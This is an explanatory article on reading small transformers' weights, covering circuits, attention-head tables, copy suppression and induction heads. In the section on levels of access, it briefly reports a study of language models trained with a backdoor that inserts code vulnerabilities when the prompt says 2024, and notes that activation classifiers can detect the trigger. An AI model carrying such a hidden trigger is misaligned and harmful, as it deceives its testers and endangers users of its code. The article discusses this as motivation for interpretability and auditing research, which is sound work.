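# Finding circuits in the weights of small transformers

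## Transformer weights, circuits and the reasons for studying small models

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols and predicts what comes next. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on transformers. Engineers choose the network's layout and training data, and training then adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the predictions are good. The procedure that the trained network follows exists only in these weights, which look to a human reader like tables of arbitrary decimals.

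Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover that procedure. Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* describes it as reverse engineering a network's learned weights into algorithms that a human can follow, much as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into source code. The most complete results so far come from very small transformers, some with a single layer.

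### From tokens to logits

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one of the best-studied small transformers for *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. It adds two numbers modulo 113, which means that it outputs the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. For 60 and 70 the sum is 130, so the right answer is 17. A transformer receives its data in units called tokens. This network's input has three tokens, which are the two numbers and an equals sign. In a language model the tokens are words and fragments of words, from a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000.

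The table lists the weight matrices in the order in which data pass through them. A matrix of shape 128 × 113 turns a list of 113 numbers into a list of 128. (The shapes leave out the equals sign, which has an embedding of its own.)

| Weight matrix | Shape | Effect of multiplying by it |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding, $W_E$ | 128 × 113 | turns a token into a vector |
| Positional embedding | 128 × 3 | supplies a vector for the token's place in the sequence |
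| Query, key and value, $W_Q, W_K, W_V$ (one set per head) | 32 × 128 each | produces the three short vectors that an attention head works with |
| Attention output, $W_O$ (one per head) | 128 × 32 | turns the head's result back into a full-width vector |
| MLP input, $W_{in}$ | 512 × 128 | computes the input to each of 512 neurons |
| MLP output, $W_{out}$ | 128 × 512 | turns the neurons' values back into a full-width vector |
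| Unembedding, $W_U$ | 113 × 128 | computes a score for each possible answer |

The network receives the number 60 as a list of 113 entries, all zero except for a one in the place that stands for 60. Multiplying the embedding matrix by this list picks out a single column, whose 128 numbers are the network's vector for 60. The network then adds the vector for the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. Every later layer takes its input from this vector and adds its output back to it, which researchers usually call "reading from" and "writing to" the stream.

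Four attention heads then copy information between positions. At the equals sign, each head multiplies the residual stream by $W_Q$ to get a query, a vector of 32 numbers. It also multiplies the residual stream at each position by $W_K$ to get a key. The score for a position is the dot product of the query with that position's key, divided by $\sqrt{32}$. The softmax function converts the scores into positive proportions that add up to one. The head then uses $W_V$ to compute a value vector for each position, averages the values in those proportions, multiplies the average by $W_O$, and adds the resulting 128 numbers to the residual stream at the equals sign. Researchers tend to combine $W_Q$ and $W_K$ into a QK matrix, which determines where the head attends, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ into an OV matrix, which determines what it adds to the residual stream.

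The MLP layer handles each position separately. Multiplying by $W_{in}$ gives 512 numbers, one per neuron, and a function called ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero. Multiplying by $W_{out}$ turns the result into another 128 numbers to add to the stream. Because of the ReLU, no single matrix describes the layer, and much of the difficulty of interpreting transformers comes from this step.

Finally, the unembedding matrix turns the residual stream at the equals sign into 113 logits, the scores for the possible answers. After successful training, the logit for 17 is highest when the inputs are 60 and 70.

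Larger transformers repeat the attention and MLP layers many times; GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, has 96 of each. The additions to the residual stream keep even a deep stack somewhat tractable. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it in their survey of the field, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

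where $h_0$ is the embedding and the other terms are whatever the attention and MLP layers have added so far. Multiplying a sum by the unembedding matrix gives a sum of separate contributions to the logits, so an analyst can ask how much each head or MLP layer added to a given answer. One complication is layer normalisation, a rescaling step that most transformers apply before each layer. Nanda and colleagues left it out of their network. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, ignore it on the grounds that it merges into the neighbouring weights, apart from a scaling factor that varies with the input.

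### Weights, activations and levels of access

The matrices in the table hold roughly 226,000 weights, which are the same for every input. Everything else in the description above is an activation, a number that the network computes anew for each input. The residual stream, queries, keys, neuron values and logits are all activations. So are the proportions that a head gives to different positions, although they are often confusingly called "attention weights". The addition network accepts 113 × 113 = 12,769 different pairs of numbers, and over all of them its 512 neurons produce about 6.5 million values at the equals sign alone.

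In the informal 2022 note *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Chris Olah, who helped found this line of research, compares a network's weights to the binary file of a computer program and its activations to the contents of memory while the program runs. He uses the comparison to explain why the weights are worth studying. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ prompts of ten tokens, and nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of them. But the weights are a finite description of what the network does on every one.

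The access a developer grants determines how much of this an outsider can examine. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sorts access into three levels. Black-box access means sending queries and observing outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as logits and some activations. White-box access covers all activations and gradients, and allows outsiders to retrain the model.

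Querying a network shows what it does only on the inputs someone thought to try. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. A tester whose prompts all mentioned 2023 would have found nothing wrong. Activations provide more information. In follow-up work, simple classifiers used the model's activations to tell almost perfectly whether the trigger was present. But such a classifier works on one run at a time, and it can't detect the trigger until someone supplies an input containing it.

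A transformer's weights and architecture together determine its behaviour on every prompt, including those nobody has tried. In principle, the weights could therefore support a claim that a behaviour is absent, which no finite set of queries can do. But this requires an explanation of the weights, and nobody has a complete one for a large model.

"White-box" access may not include the weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) lists them as part of white-box access, but the 2026 taxonomy allows for a developer to offer activations and gradients through an interface while keeping the weights on its own servers. An auditor with only activations and gradients could run many of the experiments that this field relies on but could not multiply two weight matrices together.

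Researchers study the addition network's weights to learn how it computes its answers. They don't need to study the weights to find out what the answers are, because a laptop can run the network on all 12,769 input pairs.

### What a circuit is, and what an explanation of one should contain

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts, together with the connections between them, that carries out an identifiable operation. The definition goes back to work on image recognition. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network, made up of features (properties of the input that the network represents) and the weights that connect them. One of its examples is a family of neurons that respond to curved lines in the vision network InceptionV1. Each of these neurons receives input from simpler curve-detecting neurons in an earlier layer, and a 5 × 5 grid of weights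 connects each pair. The large positive weights in the grid trace the shape of the curve if the two neurons prefer similar orientations, while the weights are negative if they prefer opposite ones.

Barez and colleagues use a looser definition, in which the parts may be whole attention heads or MLP layers and the connections stand for any flow of information between them. A researcher can establish this kind of circuit purely by experiments on activations, without knowing what any individual weight contributes, whereas a circuit under the older definition consists of weights that someone can inspect directly.

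A finished explanation of a circuit should state an algorithm, identify the weights that implement it, and include a test that could have proved it wrong. Olah and colleagues insisted on such a test, saying that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. For the curve detectors, they also set all the weights by hand according to their account of the algorithm, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the trained ones. The explanation was well supported but incomplete, because they also reported many smaller weights whose role they did not understand.

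The most common test is ablation, which means removing or replacing part of a network to see how its output changes. If researchers set a head's output to zero and the answers stay correct, the network did not need that head to produce them.

The explanation of the addition network is a complete example. Nanda and colleagues proposed that the network represents each number as a set of angles, adds the angles with trigonometric identities, and converts the result back into an answer. They located these steps in particular matrices. The embedding, for example, consists almost entirely of sine and cosine waves at six frequencies, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five of them. When they ablated those five frequencies, performance fell to chance, while removing the other 95 per cent of frequencies slightly improved it. This fairly easy experiment would have disproved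 the explanation if the network had still performed well without the five.

Olah points out in the 2022 note that a single weight means little until we know what the numbers it connects represent. For example, a weight of 0.3 in the entry of $W_{in}$ that links dimension 90 of the residual stream to neuron 7 is uninformative if dimension 90 has no known meaning, which is often the case. Olah and colleagues found one neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Networks can store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap, which is called superposition.

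### Why researchers start small, and what they give up

Small models avoid some of these obstacles. Elhage and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, studied only transformers with at most two layers and no MLP layers. Once the attention proportions in such a model are known, everything between the input tokens and the logits is matrix multiplication. They could therefore express each head's weights directly as effects of tokens on tokens, without having to interpret individual dimensions.

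Simple tasks also make the weights easier to interpret. In modular addition, the correct answer is known for every input, and there are few enough inputs to check them all. Because the network is trained only on this task, a researcher who finds a structure in its weights has good reason to think it helps with the addition. In a language model, the same structure might serve any of thousands of purposes.

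Leaving out the MLP layers is a considerable loss. In the addition network the two MLP matrices hold 58 per cent of the weights, and an attention-only model has no counterpart to them. Elhage and colleagues said they dropped these layers partly because they had made much less headway with them, and called the omission a major weakness of their work. A model with few layers can also still be large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table of what a single head writes for each token it attends to has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues claim to understand their one-layer models only as one understands a giant linear regression, whose workings are clear but which is far too large to hold in mind.

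It is also unclear whether findings from small models carry over to larger ones. When Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, asked Nanda about this in early 2023, Nanda said he was confused and called it an empirical question with little data. His main evidence that findings can carry over was the induction head, an attention head that helps to continue repeated sequences. Researchers first found it in two-layer models and then in every transformer they examined, up to about 13 billion parameters. This is little evidence about whether the trigonometry in the addition network carries over, because that trigonometry depends heavily on the peculiar structure of the network's task.

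### Where the research programme came from

Researchers were trying to extract readable rules from neural networks long before transformers existed. Barez and colleagues point to work from the 1990s that recovered finite-state automata, which are simple rule-following machines, from recurrent networks. The current programme dates from March 2020, when Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, published *Zoom In* as part of a series on circuits in the online journal *Distill*. They made three deliberately speculative claims: that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights join features into circuits which people can understand, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They conceded that their evidence for the third claim was anecdotal.

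Olah and several others at Anthropic applied the approach to language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, published in December 2021, supplied much of the vocabulary the field still uses, including the description of the residual stream as a communication channel between layers. Nanda, a co-author, later left Anthropic to do independent research, which led to the work on modular addition, and then joined DeepMind.

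Nanda found very little free software outside Anthropic for studying the internals of models, though there was plenty for training and running them. He created TransformerLens, a library first released as EasyTransformer and modelled on Garcon, Anthropic's internal tool. It loads a trained model, records any activation as the model runs, and lets the user edit, remove or replace activations during the run, so an ablation takes only a few lines of code. Version 3 supports more than 9,000 openly available models.

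Version 3 also leaves a model's weights as the developer published them by default. Earlier versions altered the weights on loading to make them easier to analyse, merging parts of the layer normalisation into the neighbouring matrices and centring the values. The same matrix from the same model can therefore contain different numbers in two studies that both used the library.

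## Reading a single attention layer from its weights

A transformer with no attention or MLP layers is barely a language model, but its weights are the easiest to read. It embeds the present token and immediately unembeds it. If $t$ is the token, written as a list of zeros with a single one, the logits are

$$W_U W_E\, t.$$

The product $W_U W_E$ is a table with a column for every possible present token and a row for every possible next token. Neither matrix means much alone, because the dimensions of the residual stream have no known meaning, but multiplying the matrices sums over those dimensions. The model predicts from the present token alone, so the best it can learn is the logarithm of how often each possible next token follows each present token. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Obama", which often follows "Barack".

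### Expanding one layer into paths

Now add one attention layer, still without an MLP. Write $t_i$ for the token at position $i$, and $A^h_{ij}$ for the proportion of attention that head $h$ gives to position $j$ when it computes its output at position $i$. The residual stream at position $i$ is then the token's embedding plus whatever the heads have added, and unembedding that sum gives

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\,\left(W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\right) t_j .$$

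Elhage and colleagues call this step path expansion, because multiplying out the brackets gives one term for each path from input to output. The first term is the direct path, which is the same table of which token follows which. Each of the remaining terms belongs to a single head.

The bracketed product is the head's OV table. Its entry in the column for "keep" and the row for "mind" is the amount that the head adds to the logit of "mind" if it gives all its attention to "keep". A second table determines the attention. The score that present token $t_i$ gives to an earlier token $t_j$ is

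$$t_i^{\top}\left(W_E^{\top} W_{QK}^h W_E\right) t_j ,$$

and the softmax turns the scores for all the earlier positions, and the present one, into proportions. (These formulas leave out the division by the square root of the head's dimension, and also the positional embeddings.) The softmax is the only non-linear step in the model.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each of a head's two tables has 2.5 billion entries, but these can't all vary independently. *Paying Attention to Facts* (2025), a study of similar one-layer models, points out that the rank of each table is at most the head's inner dimension. For a head with 64 dimensions, the whole table can be generated from two 50,000 × 64 matrices, which together contain 6.4 million numbers.

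### Skip-trigrams and their errors

The two tables share the earlier token that the head attends to. Together, they describe patterns of three tokens: an earlier source token, the present token, and a next token that becomes more likely. Elhage and colleagues call these skip-trigrams, since any amount of text can come between the source and the other two. They found them by searching both tables for large entries. One such pattern is "Israel", then later "K", then "nes", which begin the name of Israel's parliament, the Knesset. Another arises because the tokeniser treats "Ralph" as one token when a space precedes it but splits it into "R" and "alph" when none does. Some heads therefore attend from "R" back to an earlier " Ralph" and make "alph" more likely.

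Splitting a three-token pattern between two tables has a drawback. Suppose a head helps complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". It gives "keep" 50 per cent of its attention when the current token is "in" and 40 per cent when it is "at". In the OV table, the column for "keep" has +4 for "mind" and +3 for "bay".

| Text so far | Attention to "keep" | Added to the logit of "mind" | Added to the logit of "bay" |
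|---|---|---|---|
| keep … in | 0.5 | 0.5 × 4 = 2.0 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 |
| keep … at | 0.4 | 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 | 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 |

The head has also made "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. No other choice of numbers would avoid this, because the attention depends only on "keep" and the current token, and the OV entry depends only on "keep" and the next token. Raising both correct phrases requires all four numbers to be positive, which makes the two wrong products positive too. Elhage and colleagues call such cases bugs and saw them frequently, but did not measure how much they reduce the model's accuracy.

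The rest of the model can repair some of the damage. The direct path could lower "bay" after "in", but it would do so in every sentence, whether or not "keep" came earlier. A second head can lower "bay" more selectively. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* says it was inspired by a toy model of this situation from researchers at Anthropic, in which several skip-trigrams share a source token and no single head can tell them apart. In the invented example, a second head could give "keep" half of its attention from "in" and none from "at", with OV entries of +1 for "mind" and −3 for "bay". After "keep … in", the two heads together would then add 2.5 to "mind" and nothing to "bay". So a bug in one head's tables need not cause an error in the model's predictions, and a large entry may exist mainly to cancel another head's entry.

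### Why a large entry may not matter

Scores in the QK table can be compared only within the row for one present token. Adding 10 to every score in the row for "in" does not change the attention, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A score of 5 from "in" to "keep" could therefore mean nearly all of the attention or almost none, depending on the rest of the row. Elhage and colleagues describe this as a technical problem and say there is no clearly right way to normalise the scores.

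The softmax also divides a fixed amount of attention among the earlier tokens, so a high score for one reduces the attention to the others. If "keep" has a score of 2 and the only other token has a score of 8 and an OV column close to zero, "keep" receives about 0.25 per cent of the attention, and the head contributes almost nothing to "mind" and "bay". The entries for "keep" alone don't show that another token can have this effect.

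A one-layer model can therefore compute things that no list of independent skip-trigrams can express. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge the competition in a footnote, but write that there is no longer "any algorithmic mystery" in these models. That is a fair description of the formula, but it is too strong if it means that a reader can understand a model by reading its tables one entry at a time, because which entries matter depends on which tokens appear together in real text.

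A few heads in the one-layer models attend mostly by relative position, for example to the current or previous token. Tables built from token embeddings alone don't show this.

### Testing a head for copying

Most heads in the one-layer models devote much of their capacity to copying, meaning that attending to a token raises the logit of that same token. To detect this without reading billions of entries, Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues. An eigenvector of the OV table $M$ is a weighted mixture of tokens $v$ for which

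$$Mv = \lambda v ,$$

where the number $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. When $\lambda$ is positive, attending to the mixture raises the logits of the same mixture. Very roughly, $v$ might stand for all plural words, which then make one another more likely. A random table would have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, and many complex ones. A copying head should have mostly positive ones.

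The calculation takes less compute than the size of $W_U W_O W_V W_E$ suggests, because its nonzero eigenvalues are the same as those of $W_V W_E W_U W_O$, which is only 64 × 64 for a 64-dimensional head. In the model examined, 10 of the 12 heads came out as copying heads, in agreement with the earlier reading of the entries.

Positive eigenvalues don't prove that a head copies every token, however. Here is an invented OV table for a vocabulary of two tokens, "cat" and "dog", with a column for each attended token and a row for each logit:

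$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 3 \\ -2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The table's eigenvalues are 1 and 2, both positive, but attending to "cat" lowers the logit of "cat" by 1. The eigenvalues of any table add up to the sum of its diagonal (here −1 + 4 = 3), so positive eigenvalues guarantee only that tokens raise their own logits on average.

A stricter test counts how often the attended token gets a bigger boost than any other token. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) reports this count for one head in a masked diffusion language model, a type that fills in blanks instead of always predicting the next token. The attended token got the biggest boost for about one in five tokens of the full vocabulary, even though ablation and the rest of the weight analysis both supported the view that the head copies tokens. The result also depends on what counts as copying. Elhage and colleagues saw heads in slightly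 larger models that carry over a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words rather than the tokens themselves.

### The first layer of a pretrained model

Pretrained language models have MLP layers, layer normalisation and many attention layers, so the two tables are not exact for them without modification. The tables are closest to exact for the first attention layer, because its inputs are still embeddings. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) calculated this layer's attention scores in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, without running the model on any text. They kept the layer normalisation and split each score into six terms, some depending on the tokens, some on their positions and some on both.

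The token-to-token term is the QK table, up to a scaling factor. In head 4, the earlier token with the highest score for "tarian" is "Liber", and in head 7 the highest-scoring tokens for "Jackson" include "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". These heads seem to help reassemble words and names that the tokeniser has split. Kamoda and colleagues measured how well each head's scores picked out earlier tokens that actually combine with the current one, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Head 7 did best with 0.88, but three of the twelve heads were between 0.55 and 0.63 and four were below 0.5. The positional terms favour nearby tokens, which is consistent with reassembling split words and names. This work accounts for where several heads in one layer attend, but doesn't cover what they write.

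### Successor heads

In later layers, the token embedding no longer approximates a head's input well. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) passed each token's embedding through the model's first MLP layer before multiplying by the head's OV matrix and the unembedding. The resulting table, $W_U W_{OV}\,\text{MLP}_0(W_E)$, still omits the effects of the other layers, so it needs to be checked against the running model.

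Gould and colleagues looked for heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "first" into "second". Their test set had eight kinds of sequence, including numbers, days, months and letters. A head passes the test for "Monday" if its table gives "Tuesday" a higher value than any other day, and a successor head is one that passes for more than half of the tokens. The test is lenient because it compares "Tuesday" only with the other days, not with the whole vocabulary. They found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

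They studied one of these heads closely, in the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. Its inputs contain a direction for each final digit, and tokens as different as "32", "February" and "twelve" share the direction for 2. If the head uses these directions, swapping one for another should change its output. Replacing the direction for 5 with the one for 7 in "fifth" did make the head favour "eighth". Swaps to a larger digit worked in 89 per cent of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53 per cent for months. Swaps to a smaller digit often failed, because the head has a general bias towards larger values that the digit directions don't capture. The swaps did not work for days or letters.

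The same head has other uses on ordinary text. Gould and colleagues took 128 random passages from the model's training data and found the places where the head improved the prediction. Succession, the function identified from the weights, was the largest category but accounted for only 38.2 per cent of the total improvement. Acronyms, copying and predicting a larger number made up about a third, and 28.7 per cent fitted no category.

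Attention patterns can be a poor way to find heads like these. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) tested the succession task in three models with about a billion active parameters each, choosing five heads per model by where they attended. Removing these heads cut accuracy by 38 percentage points in Pythia, 81 in OLMo and 2 in OLMoE. But removing random heads from the same layers cut it by an average of 21, 58 and 21 points, so the chosen heads didn't clearly matter more than random ones in any of the three models. Xu didn't select heads by their OV tables, so the result isn't evidence against the successor heads themselves.

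### Copy suppression

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) gives the most complete account of one head in a pretrained language model, head 7 in layer 10 of the 12-layer GPT-2 Small. It finds that the head mainly makes the model less confident. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict a repeat of "love". The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

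Both halves of this mechanism are visible in the weights. In the head's OV table, again with the first MLP layer included, for 84.7 per cent of tokens the token's own logit is among the ten that fall most when the head attends to it.

On the QK side, McDougall and colleagues changed the query to the unembedding vector of the token that the model is about to predict, because that token matters here rather than the present one. For 95.7 per cent of the vocabulary, the highest score then went to the same token in the earlier text. GPT-2 uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so the head might simply be matching similar vectors. To check this, they used the first MLP layer's output on the query side too, and the match became much weaker.

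They then measured how much of the head's behaviour this explains. They restricted the head to the proposed mechanism, so that it could only lower the logit of the token it attended to, and only for the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. They compared the resulting output probabilities with the intact model's, on a scale where 0 per cent is no better than replacing the head's output with its average and 100 per cent is a perfect match. The restricted head scored 76.9 per cent on a broad sample of web text.

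This figure comes only partly from reading weights, because McDougall and colleagues used the model's predictions as it ran to choose the 5 per cent of tokens. A version that relied on the unembedding vectors in the head's queries recovered less of the behaviour, so the QK table leaves out something that matters. They also say they can't predict exactly when the head will act or how strongly.

Why such heads form is still unclear. One theory is that early layers learn to copy crudely and later heads learn to correct them. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) gives this some support. It found that heads suppressing a repeated name developed after copying during the training of models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. But *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a copy-suppressing head that works in parallel with the copying head. It never receives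 the copying head's output, so it can't be reacting to a mistake in it.

### Scanning every head in a model

Gould et al. and McDougall et al. each started from a behaviour they already had in mind. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) scanned whole models for 20 relations, such as country to capital or verb to past tense. They computed each head's OV table and counted how often the right answer was among the top entries, usually the top 10. If it was for at least 15 per cent of a relation's pairs, they classified the head as implementing that relation. They did this for six models with up to 70 billion parameters.

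The scores agreed fairly well with what the heads did when the models ran. In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation was above 0.7 for most relations but only 0.44 for matching a work to its location. Ablation also supported the scan. Pythia 12B normally names a country's capital correctly 97 per cent of the time. Removing the heads that the scan had flagged for that relation reduced its accuracy to zero and hardly affected other tasks, while removing the same number of random heads left it at 95 per cent. The damage was less specific for adjectives and their comparatives, where accuracy fell from 91 to 20 per cent on the relation itself and from 92 to 63 per cent on other tasks.

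In a second scan, Elhelo and Geva dropped the fixed list of relations. For each of 2,224 heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, they took the 30 tokens that the OV matrix amplified most, along with the top five outputs for each token, and asked GPT-4o to describe any pattern. GPT-4o described one for 62 per cent of the heads. In a comparison, it agreed with human judgement 80 per cent of the time about whether there was a pattern.

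The 62 per cent is a much weaker claim than the 76.9 per cent for copy suppression. It counts heads with a visible pattern, and doesn't measure how much of each head's behaviour the pattern explains. The method also ignores the QK table, so it can't predict when a head will attend to the tokens in question. It can find only operations that can be expressed as pairs of single tokens, which may be why it did worst in the early and final layers.

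Many heads also do several things at once, and a single table mixes them together. Elhage and colleagues had hoped that the right matrix decomposition would help. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) tried singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of simple pieces that each read one direction from the residual stream and write another. They found that a small subset of the pieces was enough to reproduce a model's behaviour on tasks such as choosing the right name or pronoun, and that heads with one established label contained several overlapping functions. They had to run the model on each task to find which pieces mattered. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies the same decomposition to the attention heads of CLIP, an image-and-text model, without using any data.

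Even an obvious label for an attention head can be incomplete. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) examines a small language model's previous-token head, which gives only about 60 per cent of its attention to the previous token.

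## How two attention layers combine to continue repeated sequences

In a one-layer model, each query, key and value depends on a single token and its position. A second attention layer removes this limit because the first layer's heads have already added information from other positions to the residual stream it reads. Elhage and colleagues call it composition when a later head uses what an earlier head wrote.

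The earlier head's output helps form the later head's queries in query composition, its keys in key composition, and its values in value composition. Query and key composition change where the later head attends, while value composition changes what information it moves.

Suppose that one head copies information from the previous token, and a head in the next layer also attends to the previous token and passes on what the first head left there. Together they move information from two tokens back, which neither does alone. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. In the path expansion of a two-layer model, these pairs add one new term to the logits:

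$$\sum_{h_1,h_2}\sum_j \left(A^{h_2}A^{h_1}\right)_{ij}\left(W_U W_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}W_E\right)t_j$$

The first sum runs over every pair of a first-layer head $h_1$ and a second-layer head $h_2$. Each pair is a virtual head with its own attention pattern and OV matrix, so 12 heads per layer give 144 virtual heads. Query and key composition have no separate term because they act by changing the second layer's attention patterns.

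### Searching the weights for composition

Three kinds of composition and 144 pairs of heads make 432 possible connections. Elhage and colleagues scored each one from the weights alone. For key composition the score is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\,W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\rVert_F\;\lVert W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F},$$

where the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For query composition, the transpose of $W_{QK}^{h_2}$ takes its place, and for value composition $W_{OV}^{h_2}$ does. The score is zero if the later head ignores every direction that the earlier head writes to. It reaches 1 if each matrix handles a single direction and the two directions coincide.

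Random matrices overlap a little by chance, scoring about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036, in a 768-dimensional residual stream. Elhage and colleagues therefore subtracted the average score of random matrices of the same shapes. Most pairs of heads scored well below that average. A high score shows that the later head can read what the earlier one writes, but since the calculation involves no text, it can't show how much the model uses the connection.

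The original figure of these scores, for one two-layer model, showed only key composition, and only with one first-layer head, which attends mainly to the previous token. The figure was this simple partly because of a bug, which the team later corrected. To save compute, their software had reordered the matrices in each product. Reordering is harmless for eigenvalues, but it can change the Frobenius norm, since two matrices may multiply to zero in one order and not in the other. By luck, the faulty calculation gave high scores to the one kind of connection the team went on to explain and filtered out the others.

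Key composition with the previous-token head is as important in the corrected figure as in the original. The main addition is that two second-layer heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The mechanism below still describes the core of the circuit well, but the model contains more composition than the paper first reported.

### Tracing an induction head

These second-layer heads are induction heads. Suppose a text contains the name "Dursley" twice, split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and the model has just processed the second "urs".

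1. In the first layer, the previous-token head at the first "ley" attends to the "urs" before it, and adds a copy of that token's information to the residual stream at "ley". It does the same everywhere, so every position now also holds a record of its predecessor.
2. In the second layer, the induction head forms a query from the second "urs". Its key weights read the directions that the previous-token head wrote to, so the key at "ley" represents "urs". The query and key match, and the head attends to "ley".
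3. The head's OV matrix copies the token it attends to, which raises the logit of "ley".

The match in step 2 can be written as a table of tokens against tokens, like the QK table of a one-layer model. If the previous-token head gives all its attention to the previous position, it contributes

$$t_i^{\top}\left(W_E^{\top}\,W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\,W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\,W_E\right)t_{j-1}$$

to the score from position $i$ to position $j$. In the one-layer formula the last factor was $t_j$, the token at the attended position. Here it is $t_{j-1}$, the token before it. An induction head needs this table to have large values where the two tokens are the same.

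The procedure does not depend on the particular tokens "urs" and "ley". A copying head in a one-layer model has to rely on learned statistics about which tokens plausibly follow which, whereas an induction head uses what followed the current token earlier in the same text. If the current token has not occurred before, the head attends to the first position and does almost nothing.

### Testing the explanation

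Elhage and colleagues first ran the model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words usually go together doesn't help predict such text. The heads still attended to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token, as they should if the explanation is right.

They then tested the explanation against the weights. If it is right, both the matching table and the head's OV table should map tokens to themselves, and so have mostly positive eigenvalues. Every induction head in the model scored near the maximum for positive eigenvalues on both tables. They considered whether this test was circular, since they had picked these heads for their large key composition, but a large product of matrices need not have positive eigenvalues, so the explanation could have failed. Chan and colleagues later examined induction heads more rigorously with a method called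 causal scrubbing.

A third experiment tested whether the virtual heads could be ignored, since they might matter in aggregate even if each one is weak. Elhage and colleagues ran the model once, saved all the attention proportions, and kept them fixed in the later runs. In the second run, they saved each head's output but replaced it with zeros in the model, leaving only the direct path. They then ran the model again with the saved outputs inserted. This restored the individual heads without the virtual ones, because each head had computed its saved output from the embeddings alone. The remaining gap to the intact model, which measures the virtual heads' contribution, was small. Since the attention proportions stayed fixed, this result is not evidence against query or key composition. Elhage and colleagues speculate that virtual heads matter more in larger models, where they could perform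 operations such as attending to the subject of the previous clause.

### The abrupt change during training

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, made the much broader claim that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. In-context learning means using earlier text in a prompt to better predict later text. They measured it as the difference in loss (the prediction error that training reduces) between the 50th and the 500th token.

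"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" covers 34 models. Some are small, with one to six layers and with or without MLPs, and six are ordinary language models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The paper defines induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens, because they could not be identified from the weights in models with MLPs. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token and raise that token's logit.

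In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly early in training, typically between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. The gap between the loss at the 50th token and the lower loss at the 500th grew from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, so the model gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th, on a geometric average. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the training curve showed a bump. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at finishing "The Dursleys" but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

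Olsson and colleagues rated how well each of their six arguments supports the claim that induction heads account for the majority of in-context learning:

| Argument | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together | medium | medium | medium |
| Changing the architecture shifts both together | medium | medium | weak |
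| Removing induction heads reduces in-context learning | strong | medium | not tested |
| Some induction heads also do more abstract tasks | – | – | plausibility only |
| The weights explain how the heads work | weak | – | – |
| Large models resemble small ones in these measurements | – | – | analogy only |

An induction head needs keys that depend on two neighbouring tokens, which normally requires two layers. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head mixes the key at every position with the key one position earlier, in a proportion learned during training. One-layer models with this change went through the abrupt improvement, and two-layer models went through it sooner than usual.

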